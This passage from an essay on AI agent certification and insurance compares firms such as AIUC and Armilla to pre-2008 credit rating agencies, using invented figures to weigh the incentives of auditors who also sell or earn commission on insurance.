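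Assessors can do good work even when the companies they assess pay them. Underwriters Laboratories did, charging a flat fee whether a product passed or failed. But a flat fee doesn't stop a company from looking for a more lenient assessor. The insurer could prevent this by choosing the assessor and billing the company.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Zeltser writes that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings. Labenz, who worked briefly in financial services, thinks the real problem was competition between agencies, because an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

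Shopping around by bond issuers inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If each agency mistakenly gives a bad bond its top rating 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an issuer that tries three agencies has a 27% chance of getting at least one top rating. Companies seeking AIUC-1 certification also choose their own auditor. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older security audit.

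Insurers covered many of these bonds and lost heavily. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that insurers could not properly assess the mortgage products and that some needed bailouts. Bad ratings hurt insurers, but insurers also added to the problem. The article quotes an OECD report which found that their guarantees raised the credit standing of complex products and made them more attractive to investors. An investor who saw a high rating and a guarantee may have thought two experts had checked the bond, though neither the rating agency nor the insurer understood it well.

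Having money at stake doesn't guarantee that assessors will be reliable. The bond insurers had a great deal at stake and still misjudged the risk. A share in the losses discourages a firm from approving a customer it knows to be dangerous, but doesn't help it recognise one. The Institute for Law & AI wants to replace developer-paid verifiers with mandatory insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Those insurers would have a better incentive than the verifiers to judge the risk accurately, but they would still need the expertise to do it.

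AI insurers are in some ways better placed than investors who relied on credit ratings. A second firm can quickly check an assessment by attacking the same agent, whereas nobody could test a mortgage bond by making house prices fall. Ordinary agents also make small mistakes all the time, so an insurer that collects incident records could discover within months that an assessor was too lenient. Finally, financial regulations pushed many investors towards highly rated bonds whether or not they trusted the ratings. Most AI certificates don't have that kind of regulatory backing yet, though those from licensed verifiers might gain it.

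The comparison is more accurate for accumulation risk. Mortgage bonds looked safe until house prices fell, and then many failed together. Hundreds of certified agents could likewise work well for years until someone found a flaw in the model they shared.

### Firms that set the standard, run the tests and sell the cover

AIUC combines jobs that other industries usually separate. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser says AIUC also runs the technical tests, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the accredited auditor runs them. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

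Kvist argues that insurance keeps AIUC honest, because AIUC loses money when a customer it has certified makes a claim. Moody's, by contrast, lost little beyond its reputation when its ratings proved wrong. Rajiv Dattani, another of AIUC's founders, told Labenz that after large losses "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business.

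There is also a good practical argument for having one firm both audit and insure. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, points out that auditors don't bear the losses and that most insurers can't run the tests. A firm that does both can find out which test results are followed by claims, then change the tests. Hartford Steam Boiler learned in much the same way from its inspections and from explosions of boilers it insured.

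But Hartford paid for the explosions itself. With AIUC, a carrier such as Beazley pays the claims and also pays AIUC a commission, as Mindgard explains. According to Why You Should Join, a firm in this position typically earns most of its revenue from commission on the premiums it brings in, and may earn a further payment if claims stay low. If AIUC has those terms, Dattani's "we don't get paid" applies mainly to the further payment. AIUC also keeps its certification fees.

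An assessor's incentives depend heavily on the size of each payment. The real terms don't seem to be public, so these figures are invented. A firm has 100 customers, who each pay it $50,000 for certification and pay the carrier a $100,000 premium. The carrier gives the firm 15% of premiums as commission, plus a $500,000 bonus if the year's claims are low. A doubtful applicant has a 10% chance of a $5 million claim, which would eliminate the bonus. If the firm passes the applicant, it earns $65,000 and gives up an expected $50,000 of bonus, for an expected gain of $15,000. The carrier gets $85,000 after commission and takes on $500,000 in expected claims.

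The risk of losing its carrier, which Kvist raises, should make the firm more careful than this calculation suggests, especially if it depends on one or two carriers. But serious claims are rare, so a lenient firm could grow for years before its carrier noticed.

Losses on Armilla's policies also fall on its insurers and reinsurers, which Lloyd's says include some Lloyd's syndicates. It isn't clear how much of Armilla's own pay depends on claims. Separate auditors such as Eticas supply some of Armilla's evidence, so it relies less on its own judgement than a firm that does all its own testing.

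Proeve objects in Insurance Thought Leadership that an evaluator's data can't be independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. Insurers have always assessed the risks they cover, but the lack of independence becomes a problem when someone else relies on the assessment, such as a bank that buys a certified AI agent or a carrier that pays for the agent's mistakes.

The carrier could make the firm pay part of each claim. With a 10% share, the doubtful applicant would cost the firm another $50,000 in expected claims, so the firm would do better to refuse it. But if a flaw in one model caused 100 claims of $5 million each, the firm's share would be $50 million, more than three times what AIUC raised in its first round. A start-up can pay a meaningful share of ordinary losses, but the carrier would still bear most of a very large one.

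The carrier can also check the firm's work. If it picked five of the 100 customers each year and paid a second firm $20,000 to retest each one, it would spend $100,000, or 1% of its premiums. Five retests would be too few to measure the firm's accuracy precisely. But the firm wouldn't know which customers the carrier would pick, so it would have a reason to test all of them properly.
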